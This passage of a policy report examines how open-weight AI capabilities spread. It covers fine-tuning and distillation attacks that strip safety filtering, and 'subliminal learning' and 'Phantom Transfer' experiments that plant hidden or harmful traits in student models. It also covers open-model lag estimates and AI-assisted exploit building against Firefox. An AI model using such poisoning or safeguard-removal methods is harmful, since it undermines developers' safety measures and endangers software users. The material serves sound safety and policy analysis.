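To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge and common sense showed no apparent loss.

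The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also did not regain the missing knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the other safeguards.

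The attack was still modest. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 305 million tokens, equal to only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. A well-funded group could train for longer on more text. It would need to have collected the right material and know how to train a model, which would stop many of the people who could remove a model's refusals.

A simpler way around the gap is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. An agent that can search the web could find such documents itself. Circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, made the models much worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both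 fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

The researchers note that a person who can find a document through a search tool could also read it without the model's help, so the model adds little in such cases. That is reasonable for a small model that repeats what is on the page, but a much more capable model could combine many papers, explain them to a beginner and plan the next experiment. It might also work out missing facts from the rest of biology. The researchers used models of 6.9 billion parameters and didn't train them to be competitive even for their size, so the results can't show whether filtering would still work on a much more capable model.

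Besides filtering out dangerous knowledge, the researchers tried teaching the models false biology from invented documents, but this mostly failed. The training often improved the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject to guess well.

Moonshot AI has since tried data removal on a far more capable model, in a different field. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

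Much of hacking is reading code, understanding it and spotting mistakes, and a developer can't remove those skills from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Biology relevant to weapons depends more on particular facts and methods that a filter can separate from the rest of the subject. If this explains the difference between the two results, removing data will protect better against some dangers than others. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ greatly in size and the tests measured different things.

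Distillation can also undermine data filtering. A filtered teacher can't pass on facts it doesn't have, but a copier can use its outputs to train a student that learned those facts elsewhere. The student would then combine the teacher's reasoning with its own knowledge of the dangerous subject. A cooperative developer can instead use distillation to strengthen a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025), who used it to make the suppression of an ability harder to undo, though they tested it only on models with at most 500 million parameters and against attacks of at most 500 steps.

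Filtering also affects only the models whose developers do it. If one laboratory filters its training data and another publishes an equally capable model without filtering, anyone who wants the missing knowledge can download the second model.

### Do unwanted traits pass from teacher to student?

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers tends to pick up the teacher's tone, opinions and mistakes, and may also pick up good habits such as admitting uncertainty. These traits are visible in the text, so a developer can look for them in the data and remove unwanted examples. Traits that nobody can see in the text are harder to deal with.

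Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass a trait to another model through training data that doesn't mention the trait. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls.

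The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made hostile and harmful. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while the original model never did.

The effect depended on the two models starting from the same weights. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights and training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta\theta_T$. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce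 the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change by about $\Delta\theta_S = \alpha J^{\top} J\,\Delta\theta_T$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \alpha\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A positive result means that the student's weights have moved partly in the same direction as the teacher's, and the result can't be negative, whatever the text is about. So even training on lists of numbers can move the student towards everything the teacher learned, including a preference for owls. If the two models start from different weights, they have different tables $J$ and the guarantee no longer holds.

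Later work found that the effect is fragile but that an attacker may be able to strengthen it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the method into a deliberate attack, which worked on several models, including GPT-4.1, even after a different model had paraphrased every training example.

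Hidden traits seem unlikely to transfer by accident when a company trains its own model on Claude's answers, because the two models started from different weights. The risk is greater among the many descendants of one popular open-weight model. Somebody could publish a tampered version, and other developers might use its outputs to train their own versions of the same model. The developers couldn't find the problem by reading those outputs, so they would have to test their trained models for traits they might not know to look for.

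## How soon can others run what the frontier can do, and on what scale?

In 2026 the best open-weight models usually matched what closed models had done two to seven months earlier. Estimates of this lag vary because researchers used different tests and counted from different dates. The lag measures only how soon others can run a capability. The number of copies they can run at once depends on how many chips they have.

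### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka dates the open model's release from the day its weights became public and considers only closed models available to the public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

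The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, although neither model had changed. An estimate made on release day will therefore show a shorter lag than one made a month later.

At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Users who can't or won't run Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind.

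All these figures measure only gaps that have already closed. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, explains why. When DeepSeek-R1 reached several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached in September 2024, it closed a gap of 4.3 months. But that gap isn't a measure of how long the best closed model of January 2025 would keep its lead, because no open model had caught up with it yet. Anyone who wants to know how much time they have must guess from earlier gaps.

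### One model, several lags

Hacking is the most carefully tested ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test single skills such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

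AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

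Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

Other researchers also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models on an Artificial Analysis index, matches it to GPT-5.4.

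| Who dated GLM-5.2 | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The same model was three to seven months behind, depending on the test. AISI and CAISI both matched it to the same closed model on hacking, which is reassuring because they used different tasks.

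The lag varies similarly for other models. Barry reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, compared with four months for general ability.

A short lag on a general index can also hide a long one in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to build an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The most capable hacking models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

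### The test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the machines on one range ran real-time antivirus software. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide its ability. It tested Kimi as released, and Kimi did not refuse any tasks.

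Kimi completed the full attack on the smallest range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version of that range, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, although two newer OpenAI models had already done so.

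Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Kimi is the better hacker. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on the smallest range is about 7% to 65% for Kimi and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) claims only that the two models perform comparably, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, so the lag here was about five months.

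Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and they cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success, which almost anyone could still afford.

However, the networks had no human defenders, who in a real company might notice the intrusion and shut it down. AISI warns that the test doesn't necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network. The test is better evidence about the lag between the two models than about the danger they pose, because both attacked the same networks.

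### Why the figures may mislead

Some tests are too easy to reveal a gap. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for the closed Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's own software test put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

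Developers can also prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. This suggests that some open-weight developers train on the public questions or on very similar ones. The gap may be larger still on real work, which no test covers exactly.

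But the private benchmarks probably exaggerate the lag somewhat. Some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults sometimes lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.AI's published results. Its overall estimate of six months falls between the public and private figures and is perhaps the best single number for mid-2026.

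Researchers don't agree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* found that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is a mistake to fit a single trend line. In their account, a leading laboratory finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then other laboratories work out what it did and catch up. They count three such cycles since 2022, with open-weight models taking half as long to catch up each time, though three cycles are too few to establish a rule.

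Every estimate also leaves out unreleased models, which a laboratory may use internally for months before it sells access. Raschka's method would also exclude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues include it, and by their account an open-weight model could build comparable exploits within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

Open-weight models can also become more capable after release. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo gave open-weight models a better harness, which closed most of their gap with Claude Opus in finding bugs. The best of them, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as GLM-5 and differs only in its later training. Anyone with the weights can make such improvements, so a test on release day gives only a lower bound on what a copied model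 can do. Better harnesses help closed models too, so open models' lag behind the frontier may not shrink.

### What a few months mean in ability

A lag in months doesn't show directly how much weaker the copy is. For that, researchers need to know how fast the frontier is moving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the copy follows the same path as the frontier, only later, then

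$$\frac{H_{\text{copy}}}{H_{\text{frontier}}} = 2^{-L/d}$$

where $H$ is a time horizon, $L$ is the lag and $d$ is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of four months leaves the copy with 46% of the frontier's horizon, and a lag of seven months leaves it with 26%.

METR found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. The copy's horizon would be between 7 and 12.5 hours, or roughly one to one and a half working days. After 3.6 more months, the frontier would reach 54 hours and the copy between 14 and 25. The copy's horizon would still be the same fraction of the frontier's, but it could do work that had recently been beyond it. If a task becomes dangerous once a model can work alone for 27 hours, the copy reaches that point four to seven months after the frontier does.

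The same lag also means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from earlier METR data, in which the horizons of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models had horizons 1.74 times as long as those of open models. With METR's newer, shorter doubling time, the same lag gives a ratio of about 2.3.

These calculations apply mostly to software tasks. For hacking, AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI uses a stricter definition of horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. At the estimated pace, a copy four months behind would have 55% of the frontier's horizon, and a copy seven months behind would have 36%. Leading models have since improved faster than that trend, so the real fractions may be lower.

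### From one copy to thousands

Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would therefore fill 20 of these chips, and processing text would take more memory. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, though prices vary, 20 would cost $60 an hour.

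Small companies and many individuals could pay that for a day. People with only a home computer have to wait longer, until a smaller model can do the same things. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier's performance within a year.

Running thousands of agents is much harder. One set of chips can serve many agents at once, because they all use the same stored weights, but each chip can produce only so many tokens a second. Beyond that limit, more agents need more chips. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Scientific American reported.

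According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 100 years for a single agent.

The cost of running that many copies of an open-weight model can be estimated from AISI's July study, which estimated what a 100-million-token attack on its cyber range cost at each developer's advertised prices. If each agent processes a million tokens an hour, most of them text that it rereads as it works, the total is 880 billion tokens, equal to 8,800 such runs. The last column of the table assumes ten times as many tokens, because agents vary a great deal in how much they read.

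| Model | 100 million tokens | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | With ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $748,000 | $7.5 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $405,000 | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $10,500 | $105,000 |

Many companies, universities and well-funded criminal groups could pay $405,000. They would get the same number of agents but probably not the same result, because GLM-5.2 is almost certainly much weaker than the model OpenAI used. DeepSeek's model is remarkably cheap, but it did worse on AISI's range than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier.

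These are prices for a hosted service, where the host can see what the agents are doing. Somebody who wants privacy needs to control the chips. If each agent generates 25 tokens a second on average, and each chip can generate 500 a second across all its agents, one chip serves 20 agents and 10,000 agents need 500 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, running them for 88 hours would cost $132,000. If each chip generated only 50 tokens a second, the job would take 5,000 chips and cost about $1.3 million.

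Getting access to 500 advanced chips may be harder than paying for them, because few people own that many and companies that rent them out know who is paying. The largest ungoverned operations would therefore probably belong to states, companies with their own data centres, or criminals who steal computing time. A small group could still run a few dozen agents privately, and AISI's $42 attacks show that a single agent can carry out some harmful tasks.

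Hosting companies can't rely on unusual volume to spot a large operation. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The 880 billion tokens in this example, spread over 88 hours, would add about 0.6% to its traffic. To spot the operation, Fireworks would have to look at what its customers' agents were doing.

### Who gains when computing gets cheaper

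The costs in this example will fall as chips improve and engineers find ways to get the same result with less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this on training. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). Everyone can also reach a higher level with the computing they already have (the performance effect), which lets those with the most computing reach new capabilities first.

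Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and efficiency then improves tenfold. A group with $10 million can now train that model, but it still trails a company with $100 million, which can now train one that would previously have cost $1 billion.

Companies with more chips also keep their advantage when models become more efficient to run. If efficiency doubles, the owner of 500 chips can run 20,000 agents instead of 10,000, while a company with 500,000 chips can run 20 million instead of 10 million. The company still runs a thousand times as many. Publishing a model's weights widens access much more abruptly, because people who download the model pay nothing for its training, but it does little to reduce the advantage of having more chips.

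That advantage can partly make up for having an older model. When AISI tested leading closed models on its ranges, their performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Two people with the same downloaded weights may therefore get quite different results if one can afford ten times as many tokens. A government with a large data centre could get more out of a six-month-old model than AISI did in its tests.

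Which effect matters more depends on the danger. If a certain level of capability is enough to cause a harm, the access effect determines how many people can cause it, and a more capable model elsewhere helps only if somebody uses it for protection. When two sides compete directly, such as attackers and defenders searching the same software for flaws, the side with more computing power can search more of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should prepare for those capabilities to become widely available afterwards.

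### What could change the lag

The lag would grow if the leading laboratories found another way to improve their models, since others would need time to work it out. It would also grow if the laboratories kept their best models to themselves for longer, because outsiders have to query a model to distil it. Tighter American chip export rules could also slow Chinese developers.

Filters on closed models may already delay the copying of some skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did badly at building exploits because Anthropic's filters kept most advanced hacking answers out of any data distilled from Claude. This fits K3's strong general scores, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. If the filters did hold K3 back, the delay was short. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published about three months after K3's, matched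 Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

If someone stole a frontier model's weights, or its developer published them, the lag for that model would fall to zero. The lag would also shrink if frontier progress slowed, because followers would have less new progress to match. Strong open-weight models shorten it too, since smaller laboratories can distil them freely.

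Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the closed frontier of late 2026 sometime in 2027. One way to check this forecast is to test open-weight models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which two OpenAI models had completed by early December 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should be able to complete it by July 2027.

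## Does wide access help cyber attackers more than defenders?

Hacking is a good test case because AISI estimates that anyone can already download a model that hacks about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. People made firm predictions about the effects of such access, and by late 2026 there was some evidence to check them against.

It is hard to predict whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, because both can run the same model on the same code. If defenders find a flaw first, they can fix it permanently. But the fix protects only the people who install it, and an attacker can succeed by finding one person who hasn't.

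### Finding flaws, exploiting them and fixing them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. A defender can often write a fix without building an exploit, but then has to get the fix onto every machine that runs the program.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks separately at finding flaws and building exploits. It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On the combined scale, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at that. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

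So the biggest recent improvement is in the skill that attackers need more. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves their staff from investigating false alarms.

The harder problem for defenders is installing fixes on every machine, since one unpatched machine may be enough for an attacker to get in. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and each has a 99.9% chance of having the latest fix. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one computer lacks it is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

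In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) points out that defenders also outnumber attackers, own far more chips and control the software, so they can check it before release. Saxe argues that a skilled team could already break into any organisation it chose, so AI may help such a team less than it helps the defenders who were losing to that team.

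That argument doesn't cover people who lacked the skill. In another article, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe writes that a private model could let one criminal supervise several hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

### The patch-gap experiment

When developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. In the meantime, anyone can study the change and work out what the flaw was. Security researchers call this period the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers could do it.

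In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write such exploits on its own. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

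Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests. An attacker would pay some of those costs only once and could then attack each new version for about $1,000. No provider blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

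The model needed more than the published fixes to attack the most recent versions; it also needed a separate flaw that nobody had disclosed. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. This should make similar attacks harder.

GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, on which the researchers also spent about $100,000. They don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They also don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

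Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* notes that an attacker with a working exploit must still find targets, deliver it and avoid detection. But building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to Windows, whose source code isn't public. Keeping source code secret therefore protects software less than it used to, at least against the strongest models.

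Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. Suppose developers publish fixes evenly through the week, each fix goes out in the next release, and users install it at once. An attacker who needs 48 hours to turn a published fix into an exploit would have one ready before the update for about 71% of fixes, and an attacker who needs 12 hours would for about 93%. With daily releases, the slower attacker would always be too late and the faster one would be in time for half of the fixes. In practice, users take longer to install updates, which gives both attackers more time.

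### What happened in 2026

Researchers record newly disclosed software flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was about 48,000. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before. Because the total number of flaws had doubled, the number exploited also roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400 if the share was 1.4% in both years.

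Other counts show slower growth. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) uses the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By the end of September, additions to the list were up 37% on a year earlier, while published flaws were up 105%. Additions had already risen by 30% the year before, so they grew only somewhat faster in 2026.

Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Woollacott (2026) reports Google's growth figure as almost 100% in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, presumably compared with the same months of 2025.

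Microsoft had the widest gap between flaws discovered and flaws exploited. According to *There's only so much code* (Dontje and Younan, 2026), Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June and 975 in September, and attackers had exploited three of the 975. In October it published 1,415, and attackers had exploited one. Dontje and Younan work for Cisco's security research group, Talos, which sells protection for software that customers haven't yet patched.

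None of these figures measures damage. The government list counts distinct flaws, as Martin Hinton (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, so a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against ten thousand. Flaws also appear on the list only after someone finds evidence of an attack, which can take months.

The 1.4% share is harder still to interpret. The tracking site Zero Day Clock refuses to divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the published total. AI also lowers the exploited share when defenders use it to find obscure flaws in old code, even if attackers are as active as before.

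Google's findings on how attackers work are more informative. The growth came mainly from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, and much less from zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were within a week. The discovery was meant to help defenders, but attackers used it before everyone had installed the fix.

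One would expect this pattern from the Firefox experiment, but the pattern doesn't prove that attackers used AI. Google calls that only a possibility. Rosendahl found little change in the fastest attacks. About 29% of the 2026 flaws on the government list were added on the day they were published, up two percentage points from 2025. A third of the flaws added to the list dated from 2025 or earlier, which means many victims still hadn't installed old fixes.

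AI also produces a lot of useless attack material. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers had examined more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. Fake exploits were common for well-known flaws, and when reviewers rejected an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub, it was usually because the entry contained no exploit.

Direct evidence that attackers use open-weight models is scarce. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. "Open-source" could refer to the model or only to the software around it. Developers of open-weight models have no logs of private use, so public evidence would be scarce even if criminals used these models often.

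In late October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and flaws in the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". The specialists who respond to break-ins were reportedly overstretched. Soon afterwards, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before AI could hack. VulnCheck's share was still about 1.4% in mid-November, but that was too early to show what attackers would do with October's flaws.

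### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. He later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that there was about an even chance they had been.

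Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, disagreed with the warnings from the start. But in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Interconnects, he conceded that the threat to software was more concrete than earlier fears about open models, such as those about biology after GPT-4.

In the autumn Lambert went further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and anyone had been able to download it for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought a Mythos release would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing problems rather than causing a sudden jump in risk. He also thought people who predicted unprecedented harm from current open-weight models were probably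 wrong.

After Black October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely defended the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert a poor word for a period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software, at considerable cost. Lambert gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse, and thought the important distinction was between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

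Lambert's original argument has a weakness that the later article doesn't remove. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had used those months to fix flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. An attacker with Mythos in April could have searched for those flaws before they were fixed. GLM-5.3's quiet first month may therefore show that a head start works, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened without one.

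It is also only a month. Criminals need time to set up a new model, and victims need time to notice a break-in.

Anthropic's research on patches gives a reason to expect more harm even without a sudden catastrophe. If few attackers could turn a new patch into an exploit because the work needed rare expertise, a model that supplies the expertise increases the number who can. This is compatible with the acceleration Lambert describes. Anthropic and Lambert disagree partly about how large an acceleration has to be to count as a disaster. Anthropic has a commercial reason to set that threshold low because it sells closed models, while Lambert has some reason to set it high.

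### The case that open models arm defenders

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. Z.AI makes a similar case, claiming that the GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, Axios reports. Z.AI also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

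*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses an older argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws in software are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can change the code. An army gains much less by publishing the location of its mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

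Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. He says a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Delangue and Papadatos have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can install and run a large model during an emergency. Mozilla can send a fix to 200 million Firefox users. A hospital may depend on old equipment and a small technical staff, and even with a perfect list of its flaws, it would lack the people to fix them. Open models probably help Hugging Face and Mozilla a lot and leave the hospital facing more attackers.

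Defenders could also use closed models, so publishing weights benefits them only where open models add something. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block such users. If so, open weights help attackers more than they help defenders who have vetted access to a closed model. But the Hugging Face incident shows that this access can fail when defenders most need it. If providers could check defenders' identities in advance, Delangue's argument would be considerably weaker. Saxe nevertheless wants American laboratories to release more open models, partly because of the risk of leaving that market to others.

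### What happens as both sides invest more

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their work as showing that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help the attacker while overall investment is low. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more investment tends to help the defender once overall investment is high.

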